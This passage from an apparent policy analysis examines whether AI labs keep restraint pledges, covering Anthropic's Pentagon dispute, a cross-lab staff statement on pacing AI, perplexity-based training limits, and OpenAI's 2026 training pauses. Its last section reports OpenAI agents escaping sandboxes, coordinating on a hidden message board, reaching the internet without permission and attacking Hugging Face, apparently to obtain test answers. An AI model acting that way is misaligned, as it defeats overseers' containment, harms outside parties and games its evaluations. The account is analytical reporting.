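Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled on 27 August that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In Washington, an appeals court upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority thought the designation was reasonable and accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly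 constrained model might shut down during an operation. Lin had found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the department had it.

Neither ruling is final. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that it probably would. The government's appeal in the California case was still open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. At the start of December, Anthropic was therefore shut out of defence contracts, but Lin's ruling protected its civilian government work and its other business with military contractors. Parts of the government had kept dealing with the company. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos,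 then its newest model, and according to news reports, the National Security Agency was already deploying it.

### What OpenAI signed and what its staff wanted

Hours after the ban, OpenAI announced its own agreement. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the department may use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", but only through the cloud, where OpenAI runs its own safety software and can check for breaches. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI* lists the company's limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI thought the agreement gave it more guardrails than Anthropic had ever had, and told the government that Anthropic did not deserve the designation. Amodei called OpenAI's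 safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked internal post, then apologised for its tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026).

The two companies claimed nearly the same limits but protected them in different ways. Anthropic's terms could forbid lawful uses, but the company could not detect them. OpenAI can look for forbidden uses, but it accepted wording based on what the law allows, and Amodei complained that the law allows too much. OpenAI's protection therefore depends on how the contract defines surveillance and on whether the company would block its customer.

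Hundreds of employees at rival companies took Anthropic's side. In the open letter "We Will Not Be Divided", staff at Google and OpenAI urged their leaders to refuse the same two uses. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported over 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google, and Fortune (2026) put the total at nearly 900 by 10 March. The Decoder reported that more than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits. Thirty-eight people from major AI companies filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over its Pentagon deal.

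*Open letter from employees of Google and OpenAI in support of Anthropic* (Reece, 2026) quotes the signers' reasoning, which is close to the logic of a race model. They thought the Pentagon was using each company's fear that the other would give in, and that this works only "if none of us know where the others stand". The letter showed each company what the other's staff thought, but not what the other's leaders would sign.

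### Convictions with and without a price

George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton proposed in *Economics and Identity* (2000) that people lose something when they act against their idea of who they are. In their theory, people belong to social categories, each with norms for how its members should behave. Someone who breaks a norm suffers a loss of identity. Other members may suffer one too, and may punish the offender to relieve their own loss.

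Suppose breaking a promise would gain a company's leaders V. It would cost them I in identity, and L if their colleagues punished them, for instance by resigning. There are three cases:

- If V is less than I, the leaders keep the promise even when nobody is watching.
- If V is between I and I + L, they keep it only if they expect colleagues to punish a breach.
- If V is more than I + L, they break it.

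With invented figures of $500 million for I and $1 billion for L, the leaders would turn down a $200 million contract even without the threat of resignations. They would turn down $1 billion only if they expected resignations, and they would accept $2 billion either way. Identity economics therefore predicts that leaders will eventually abandon a pledge if the pressure on them keeps growing, but that they will hold out longer if their staff care about it. Leaders can also abandon a pledge when the sum on offer stays the same, because norms change. If they come to believe that a responsible laboratory must stay at the frontier, they lose little identity by withdrawing a promise to stop.

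The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied values that people refuse to trade for money, which he called sacred values. Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca called them "protected values". In an experiment that Tetlock and colleagues published in 2000, participants read about a hospital administrator who could pay for a boy's liver transplant or save the hospital $1 million. They thought worse of an administrator who deliberated for a long time, even if he chose the boy. When the choice was between two boys' lives, long deliberation improved their opinion of him.

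If a company treats its pledge as a protected value, one it won't trade for money, a bigger offer or a bigger fine won't break the pledge and may harden it. Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues (2007) found something similar among Israeli settlers and Palestinian refugees. Those who held the disputed issues sacred were angrier about a peace deal when it came with money. People give up a protected value more easily when somebody presents the choice as one between two protected values. Hegseth tried this when he accused Anthropic of putting ideology above American lives. Anthropic's leaders had done the same with the pause pledge, arguing that if a careful company stopped alone, it would leave safety to careless ones.

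Anthropic's conduct only partly fits Tetlock's account. The company told the court that dropping the two limits would "contradict our deeply held values", and it refused despite an explicit threat. But Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders had offered in December to consider exceptions if the department called for permission, an offer we would not expect if the limits were protected values. The weapons limit also rested on reliability, so it should lapse if the models become reliable enough. The objection to surveillance fits a protected value better, because a more accurate model would make the surveillance more harmful.

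Allison warned about inferring motives from actions, so evidence from before the ultimatum counts for more. The two limits had been in the department's terms from the start, and in January Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against such abuses. Both show that the conviction came before the February confrontation, though a company can also plan its reputation in advance.

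### Why a banned use is easier to refuse

| | Promise to pause | Ban on two military uses |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity of the line | Depends on the company's own tests of danger and safeguards | Named uses, with some dispute about wording |
| Who would be harmed | Possibly everyone, in a catastrophe that may never come | Americans under surveillance; soldiers and civilians near an unreliable weapon |
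| If a rival goes ahead | The danger remains and the company loses its place | The harm may still happen, but without Claude |
| Staff agreement | Long internal argument over replacing it | Broad support among rivals' staff; no public split at Anthropic |
| Cost of keeping it | Potentially years without a better model | At first one contract, later a feared loss of billions |

The algebra is the same for a pause and a contract when a rival goes ahead. In the earlier game between two laboratories, if one builds, the other gains (1 − p)W by building too, because the danger is there anyway. If a company's rival will supply the surveillance tools, the company likewise gains the value of the contract by supplying them. A player that cares only about outcomes takes the gain each time. One that minds taking part will refuse if the cost to its identity is larger than the gain. With W = 1 and a 20%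 chance of catastrophe, a laboratory would keep a pause only if that identity cost were more than 0.8, or 80% of the value of winning the whole race, while a far smaller one is enough for a company to turn down a contract.

People also feel guilt about the two acts differently. Anthropic's staff joined to build AI models, not to spy on their fellow citizens, and many of them believe that building models carefully is a service to the world. An employee can therefore feel that a pause betrays the mission as much as a dangerous training run does. Refusing to help with surveillance creates no such conflict, except perhaps with a duty to the military.

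A ban on a named use is also simpler to administer than a pause, because the company only has to refuse when a customer asks. A pause begins only when employees report that a model is dangerous, which gives them a reason to find that it isn't. The ban also left the rest of the business running, whereas a pause on training can't be applied to some customers and not others. Anthropic could give up the restrictions it cared about less, go on selling Claude for everything else, and offer to help the department move to another supplier.

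Hegseth's penalties removed much of that advantage because they threatened the rest of Anthropic's business. Amazon and Google, which supply much of its computing power, are also military contractors. If they had obeyed his order literally, Anthropic might have struggled to train new models at all.

### What the refusal cost and what it earned

Anthropic feared that the full measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers contacted it with worries, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic supplied these figures while trying to show harm in court. On 5 March, however, it told customers that the designation letter did not affect the vast majority of them. The Washington judges who declined to suspend the designation in April described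 a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

There is less evidence that the refusal benefited Anthropic. The signatures show that hundreds of researchers at competitors agreed with the company, which should help it recruit, but signing a letter is much easier than changing jobs. Anthropic had ample cash in October and was preparing to sell shares, so the dispute didn't ruin it. But demand for its models was growing for many other reasons, so total revenue or headcount can't show how many customers or recruits came because of the refusal.

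The strongest evidence against a purely commercial motive is that OpenAI found a way to sign. A company that wanted both the contract and a reputation for restraint had good reason to look for similar wording, and OpenAI said it had asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to everyone. Anthropic may have been holding out for better terms, since talks continued into March. It also refused publicly when it could have let the deadline pass without comment. If Lin is right that the government was punishing the criticism, going public hurt Anthropic more than refusing did. A company seeking a reputation for restraint would want that publicity, but people who thought silence would make them complicit would also be expected to speak out.

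Prediction 3, that a laboratory drops an unenforced unilateral pledge when it begins to bind, fits this case poorly. The limits began to bind in autumn 2025, and keeping them became dangerous on 24 February. Anthropic kept them through the loss of its defence contracts and months of litigation. The version of the prediction that held up for the pause pledge, in which "begins to bind" means threatening the company's competitive position, fits somewhat better, because Anthropic may have expected the courts to stop the worst penalties, as Lin did within a month. But Amodei had to answer Hegseth before any judge had ruled, so he accepted at least some risk of serious damage.

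In race models, Prediction 3 holds because stopping is futile while a rival keeps building. Anthropic's ban on two uses isn't a pause commitment, so the case doesn't refute the prediction for long pauses. It does count against the broader belief that AI companies abandon any promise once keeping it becomes expensive.

### When conviction favours speed

Amodei opened his refusal by affirming the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies and defeat their autocratic adversaries. He wrote that Anthropic had forgone several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, and had lobbied for export controls on chips. By his account, the company had already given up revenue for its ideology before the Pentagon dispute, and that ideology included maintaining an American lead in AI.

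Someone who holds that belief has a reason to oppose a pause that doesn't bind China. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the belief raises the enmity between teams. For a leading team that is 0.2 ahead, a rise in enmity from 0.5 to 1 increases the chance of disaster from 60% to 80%. If the democratic lead is itself a protected value, evidence of danger may not do much to win support for a pause, because giving up the lead for safety would look like a betrayal. A forecaster who knows that a laboratory's leaders act on conviction therefore still needs to find out which conviction a pause would violate.

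## The "Pacing the Frontier" statement of July 2026: staff who press several companies at once

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of competing AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing AI development, in case AI systems start to automate AI research faster than people can control. Earlier in the year, staff at rival companies had backed Anthropic's limits on two military uses of AI, but the July statement concerned the speed of the whole industry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also signed it.

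The statement argues that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to slow everyone together. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down now. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, who had talked to many of the signers. Wildeford said that "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of one, with an outside body to support it.

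A single profit-maximising company could have made the same request, because in a prisoner's dilemma each laboratory would welcome an outsider who could enforce a mutual pause. It gives up almost nothing by asking. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. On this account, the signatures were good publicity for a position that management already held.

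### Who signed

A copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved on the first day has 1,134 signers. The total was 1,224 a day later, and more than 1,300 by 4 August, according to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces an estimate of each company's share, which divides early signatures by the number of employees on LinkedIn:

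| Company | Signers | Share of staff | Senior signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% | Dario Amodei, chief executive; Jared Kaplan, chief science officer |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist; Mark Chen, chief research officer |
| Google | 199 | 1.9% | Anca Dragan, head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind |
| Meta | 62 | No estimate | Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist |

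The Meta count comes from akrolsmir's slightly earlier copy. Google's share is probably too high, because the headcount covers only DeepMind but the signers include people from Google Cloud. Mowshowitz noted that xAI was conspicuously missing.

Almost a quarter of the first-day signers withheld their names. Some may have disliked publicity, but others may have doubted that their employers would welcome the signature. During the 2023 board crisis, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to resign. In July 2026, 350 of its roughly 10,000 employees signed the statement, which was a request to the government and contained no threats.

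### Leaving and speaking up

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people disappointed by an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Managers listen more closely to people who might leave. But if those who care most leave first, fewer people remain to argue for change.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, signed the statement in July and announced on 8 September that he was leaving, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Hubinger also thought Anthropic was trying its best. If people who think like Coxon keep leaving, the staff who remain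 will be less likely to insist on a pause.

Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, used Hirschman's idea to explain why AI researchers had won several disputes with their employers. In 2018, about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, and within months Google announced that it wouldn't renew the contract. Belfield attributed such successes partly to bargaining power, the ability to impose losses on the other side in a dispute while withstanding one's own. AI researchers were scarce and hard to replace, and many were willing to leave. In a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought harmful, compared with 5% of all technology workers. Their position was weakened by a lack of unions and by non-disclosure agreements that kept people quiet even after they left.

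Belfield also described AI staff as veto players, people who must agree before a change can happen. His example was autonomous weapons, which most AI laboratories weren't building, so staff could keep it that way by refusing to help. Staff who want a pause are in a weaker position because the laboratories are already racing. They have to persuade everyone else who can block a pause, unless enough staff refuse to work that training stops anyway.

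### Bargaining power when models write the code

Whether a walkout would stop training depends on how much of the work people still do. Belfield warned that staff would lose power if their employers needed fewer highly skilled workers. By June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code, and in September OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern".

The share of code that models write is a poor guide to the staff's bargaining power. If models write 80% of the code but only people can choose the experiments and work out why a training run failed, a walkout still stops the research. Once models can do those jobs tolerably well, management can continue with a small staff. Until then, automation makes the remaining people more valuable, because a researcher who directs a team of AI agents takes away more output by leaving than one who writes code by hand.

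Staff also have power because they see models that the public doesn't. Belfield called AI researchers an epistemic community, meaning a network of recognised experts with shared beliefs and a common policy aim. He thought such groups were most persuasive when an issue was new and uncertain. Automation hasn't weakened this kind of power, because as unreleased models become more capable, outsiders depend more on employees to learn what they can do.

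The power to stop work has probably shrunk for most engineers and grown for a few senior researchers, who will lose it too if AI research becomes fully automatic. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, warns that "a few people operating a large computer" may soon manage projects that would have taken thousands of experts. He is worried about society as a whole, but an AI company run that way wouldn't need its staff's consent. Employees who may want a pause later therefore have a reason to press for one while the company still needs them.

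### Why rivals' staff may agree at the same time

In most race models, laboratories affect one another only through their moves, such as speeding up or cutting safety. A forecaster using such a model might estimate the probability that each company would accept a pause, then multiply the probabilities. That is correct only if the companies' attitudes are independent.

The views of staff at different AI companies are probably not independent. AI researchers attend the same conferences, read the same papers and sometimes change employers. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, signed the statement as chief scientist of Thinking Machines, a newer laboratory. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* also lists Jan Leike, a former OpenAI executive who now works at Anthropic. Two careers don't establish how often people move, but the shared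 statement is evidence that staff at rival companies have similar worries.

Suppose there are two laboratories, and the insiders at each have a 40% chance of accepting a pause. If their attitudes are independent, both accept with probability 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. Now suppose that researchers everywhere are either alarmed or calm, with equal probability. When they are alarmed, each laboratory's insiders accept with probability 70%, and when they are calm, with probability 10%. Each laboratory's overall chance is still 40%, but the joint results change:

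| | Independent | Correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 16% | 25% |
| Only one accepts | 48% | 30% |
| Neither accepts | 36% | 45% |

With four laboratories, the chance that all accept rises from under 3% to 12%, although no company has become more cautious on average.

Correlation also lets a leader infer something about a rival's staff from their own. In the earlier game between two laboratories, with a 20% chance of catastrophe, pausing was the better choice only if a laboratory put the chance that its rival would pause above 44%. Suppose a laboratory pauses if its insiders accept and its leader is confident enough about the rival. If the two staffs' decisions are independent, a leader whose own staff accept learns nothing about the rival's staff, leaves the estimate at 40% and keeps racing. If the decisions are correlated, the leader's estimate rises to 25/40, or 62.5%, which is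 enough to pause.

A laboratory outside this network removes much of the benefit. If a third company has an independent 10% chance of accepting, the chance that all three accept is 2.5%. This is why it matters that xAI is nearly absent from the list. The signers' companies also compete with Chinese laboratories. Correlation also makes it more likely that all the companies refuse together.

Shared evidence could produce the same pattern without any contact between staff. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and every laboratory's leaders learned of the danger at about the same time. Laboratories that each acted as a single player would also become more willing to pause together if they all revised their estimates of the risk. Actual pauses have not coincided so far, since OpenAI halted some training in the summer and Anthropic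 announced its delay on 30 November.

### From voluntary slowdowns to a shared limit

During 2026, chief executives repeatedly said they would support slowing down, usually on condition that others did too. On 4 June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause. The day after the July statement, Altman told reporters that he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace AI. Amodei's essay followed in September, and his rivals supported it.

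In *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September, Pachocki asked for something less conditional. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, and said OpenAI would hold back further scaling alone if necessary. But he thought defenders needed powerful AI to protect against other people's AI, and considered this the best argument for continuing quickly.

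On 22 November, he proposed a way to define a common limit. A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or a piece of one, and perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions are. If the model gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n tokens that actually come next, then:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Perplexity is e raised to the log-perplexity. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens, and a log-perplexity of 0.69. Lower is better, and the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026).

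Pachocki expected further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. He wanted developers to promise not to cross shared limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone might be a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. He did not set a first limit or a start date. Altman supported the idea, according to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026).

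In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) objected that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two equally good models each give a passage a total log-probability of −12. The model that splits the passage into 12 tokens has a log-perplexity of 1.00, and the one that splits it into 16 has 0.75, so only the second would fall below a limit of 0.80. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this was easy. In this example, dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the difference.

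Progress that perplexity misses is harder to deal with. The measure covers pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, but not the later training that teaches it to reason and use tools. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they came out almost three years apart. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, studied 19 reasoning models that anyone can download and found that capabilities at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as at the frontier of such models. If this holds for the leading companies too, a perplexity limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, suspected that a company could also raise its perplexity on purpose with little loss of the abilities it cared about.

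OpenAI published its own scores with the proposal. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledged that the scores gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. On 30 November, Mowshowitz was still urging Anthropic and Google to publish theirs.

This episode only indirectly supports Prediction 5, that restraint depends on how well rivals can see each other's progress. OpenAI gave up some secrecy because its chief scientist believed that a common limit would need a common measure. But no company had agreed to a limit, so there was no restraint for the disclosure to affect. Without an agreement, Armstrong and colleagues' result may be more relevant, since a rival that learns it is close behind has more reason to cut corners.

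### Models that staff fear releasing

Two days after Pachocki's proposal, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on internal debates at both companies, drawing on more than two dozen sources. Many employees no longer believed that their companies could safely release their most capable internal models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted all training of new models to stop. Researchers feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several employees thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

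OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage. Two dozen sources are enough to show that there was a serious argument, but not what share of the staff was on each side, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter.

Keeping models internal could also make a mutual slowdown harder. If companies respond to their staff's fears by releasing less but training just as much, rivals will know less about one another's progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that makes it easier to race in secret. Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged a related problem: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

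The dispute also complicates Prediction 2, that a mutual pause can sustain itself once the perceived chance of catastrophe passes a threshold. If that threshold is 10%, as in the earlier two-player example, and a company's researchers put the chance at 15% while its executives put it at 5%, the researchers see a stag hunt and the executives see a prisoner's dilemma. Hubinger, Amodei and Musk have all given estimates at or above 10%, yet the laboratories had not begun a mutual pause by early December. That doesn't refute the prediction, which is about whether a pause can last and not whether anyone will start one, but high estimates of the danger clearly weren't enough to start one.

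### A cheap request with an uncertain beneficiary

Most employees had little to lose by signing, especially once their employers had endorsed the statement. Statements of support are also weak evidence of intent in a stag hunt. In the earlier game, even a laboratory that intends to race does better if its rival pauses, so it has a reason to say it supports a mutual pause. Employees' signatures are somewhat better evidence than a company's announcement, because hundreds of people would have to go along with a bluff.

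New York Assemblymember Alex Bores accused technology companies of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. If he is right, OpenAI endorsed the idea of slowing the industry while resisting one way of checking on it.

Others suspect that the signers' companies want rules that protect their lead. The statement doesn't specify a policy tool, and the effect would depend on which one was chosen. A limit on the most advanced models would let followers catch up, while expensive audits and licences would hurt small competitors most. The chief scientists of two newer laboratories, Thinking Machines and Inherent, signed the statement, which is slight evidence against the suspicion. On the other hand, the programmer Simon Willison notes that shortly before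 the statement, Anthropic had not signed a letter supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download. Amodei had also called for a crackdown on large-scale copying of models' abilities.

Critics can also ask why people who run AI companies need the government to slow them down. On 4 September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws told the laboratories to set up a joint pacing framework themselves, immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026). Most signers can't stop their company, though they can leave it. Amodei could propose a pause, and Altman has said that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do. Even if no leader would accept a long pause alone, companies can agree on common measurements or let outsiders check their work without waiting for the federal government.

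The US government offered little help. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't. Later that month, six companies signed a White House accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a formal endorsement of self-regulation. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Amodei called it only "a start".

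Prediction 6, that what happens inside a laboratory does not matter, would be in doubt if staff had forced a company to do something expensive that its management opposed. Google's withdrawal from Project Maven comes close to such a case. Nothing that staff are known to have won in the autumn of 2026 comes close, because OpenAI's management helped to word the statement and Pachocki is an executive. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems.

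The share of staff who signed differs between companies, which will allow a better test in future. About one in ten Anthropic employees signed, compared with about one in fifty at Google. If insiders influence what their company does, Anthropic should hold to a shared limit more firmly than Google, even when both have the same lead and see the same danger. Anthropic's chief executive also signed, so a forecaster would still have to separate his influence from the staff's.

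## OpenAI's training pause of summer 2026: decisions by routine and reaction

In late July 2026, OpenAI halted part of its training for two weeks because its models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had never before paused development over safety.

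A single rational player could also have paused and then resumed training, because the breach was new information. Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenAI had put the chance of a serious flaw in its containment at 20%, and that a breach like this happens half the time if there is a flaw and 2% of the time if there isn't. After the breach, the chance of a flaw is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.016), or 86%. If a halt means a loss of 1 and training with flawed containment means a loss of 4, the expected loss from carrying on rises from 0.8 to 3.4, so the company stops. Once repairs bring the chance of a flaw down to 10%, the expected loss falls to 0.4 and the company starts again.

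Legal liability is also a reason to pause. A company that knows its models have attacked someone and keeps training without changing anything would find a second attack much harder to defend in court.

The behavioural theory of the firm also predicts a stop and a restart, but it doesn't require anyone to estimate the danger. The company stops after a visible failure and restarts when somebody has fixed the problem.

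### Good enough, one goal at a time

Cyert and March set out the theory in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), which builds on March's picture of the firm as a coalition to explain how firms make everyday decisions. Managers don't have the time or knowledge to compare every option, so they take the first one that meets their targets, which Simon called satisficing. A satisficing laboratory checks whether its present level of safety is acceptable and, if so, turns to something else without looking for the level that maximises its expected value.

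Cyert and March thought that firms seldom settle conflicts between their targets. Instead, each department pursues its own target, and the leadership attends to one target after another. They called this the quasi-resolution of conflict. A factory can spend the spring filling customers' special orders and the autumn cutting the costs of those orders. The contradiction does little harm as long as nobody has to face both demands at the same time.

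When a firm misses a target, its people first look for a solution near the symptom, and they widen the search only if that fails. They stop when the problem seems solved, so a firm with no visible problem searches little.

Organizations make most of their other decisions by standard procedures. Cyert and March studied how a department store set its prices and found that for ordinary goods the buyer divided the cost by 0.6 and moved to the nearest price ending in 95 cents. An item that cost $6 came to $10 and sold for $9.95. Their model of the buyer's rules predicted 188 of 197 prices to the cent without estimating how demand would respond.

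The theory's last element is slack, the resources a firm has beyond what it needs to keep its members participating. A laboratory can lend spare engineers and chips to a safety problem, but if it has already promised every chip, it has to take some from a group that will object.

### How a standard slips

The performance that an organisation regards as satisfactory is its aspiration level. It comes partly from the organisation's own past, and a common rule for updating it is:

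new aspiration = a × old aspiration + (1 − a) × last performance

The weight a, between 0 and 1, measures how slowly the aspiration moves. Suppose a laboratory scores its own safety, aspires to 60 and stays at 50. With a = 0.5, the aspiration falls to 55 and then to 52.5, so the shortfall goes from 10 to 5 to 2.5. The problem seems less urgent although safety has not improved. If the laboratory ignores any shortfall below 3, it stops worrying after two updates, or after twelve with a = 0.9.

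The standard also depends on how rivals perform. Suppose a company's product has always scored 60 and a competitor launches one that scores 70. If the company gives equal weight to its own past score and its rival's score, its aspiration rises to 65, and it now falls 5 points short even though its product is no worse.

Henrich Greve tested these ideas on American radio stations in *Performance, Aspirations, and Risky Organizational Change* (1998). He measured performance by audience share and compared it with two standards, the station's own record and the results of other stations in the same market. The risky change was a switch of format, which can drive away existing listeners without attracting new ones. Stations became less likely to switch as their performance rose relative to their aspirations, and the decline was steeper above the aspiration level than below it. This change in slope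 suggests that managers treat the aspiration level as a dividing line between success and failure, since a constant slope would have meant that only performance mattered.

In a 2003 study of large Japanese shipbuilders, covering roughly 25 years from the early 1970s, Greve found that firms spent more on research and launched more new products when their profitability was low relative to their aspirations. They also spent more on research when they had more slack.

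The firms Greve studied were mostly risking their own money. A laboratory that rushes out a model also puts other people at risk, and his results don't show that firms take more risks with other people's safety. There is some evidence that companies have aspirations for safety too. Joel Baum and Kristina Dahlin (2007) studied accidents on American freight railroads and found that a railroad learned more from other companies' experience when its accident record was far from its aspiration, and more from its own experience when the record was close.

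### From the breach to the restart

OpenAI tests its models in isolated computing environments called sandboxes. The trouble started in May, well before July, when AI agents that were supposed to work separately during training began leaving notes for one another in a shared software service. By late May, some had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team had noticed. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about a cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff traced the activity to the agents, and those on call advised that the test didn't need to stop.

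Early in July the agents' activity knocked out the shared service. OpenAI took it offline, removed the credentials they had misused, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July. The next day, agents found another way out and went on to attack Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to their test. METR (2026), which investigated with the research group Redwood Research, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the unauthorised message board, 700 of which joined the attack.

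OpenAI spotted suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to the attack the next day. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' part in the attack and announced strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". It was regularly briefing its Safety and Security Committee on these controls. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then decided case by case what could resume.

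OpenAI disclosed the wider slowdown on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks the company had halted reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller runs and work on customer products continued.

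OpenAI's two stated reasons for slowing down were the breach and Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in it. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the top cybersecurity tier in its Preparedness Framework. A model in that tier can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

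The held run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that new safety and security requirements for its training environment were in place by then. The same post, dated 1 September, confirmed that Astra was Critical, and OpenAI released the model two days later.

On 20 September an agent escaped again through a gap in the network restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models until it had checked the repair and attacked its own system again to look for other gaps. Training resumed on 1 October, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

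### A threshold or an alarm?

OpenAI had a written rule that could have caused the summer pause. According to Forlini, the Preparedness Framework committed the company to pausing development when a model reached the Critical tier, to allow time to work out further safeguards. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

The dates don't fit that account of the two-week halt. Kahn says the halt began in late July, but OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August, from evaluations run over the previous few days. OpenAI's leaders may have guessed what the evaluations would show. Still, a company has good reason to prefer being seen as following its plan rather than reacting to an emergency.

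On 7 August, the threshold itself led OpenAI to stop any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and many of those jobs were still waiting on 18 August. The longer hold on the largest run, for future versions of Astra, could have come from the breach, the threshold or both.

September offers a cleaner comparison because a new escape led to a new halt without any model reaching a new tier. This halt was broader than July's, covering training, evaluations and any use of the most capable models with tools. OpenAI did not pause again when it finally confirmed that the threshold had been reached. By 1 September, the large run had been going for four days and the release was imminent. The Critical rating determined what protections OpenAI had to build, but the alarms had more influence on when it paused.

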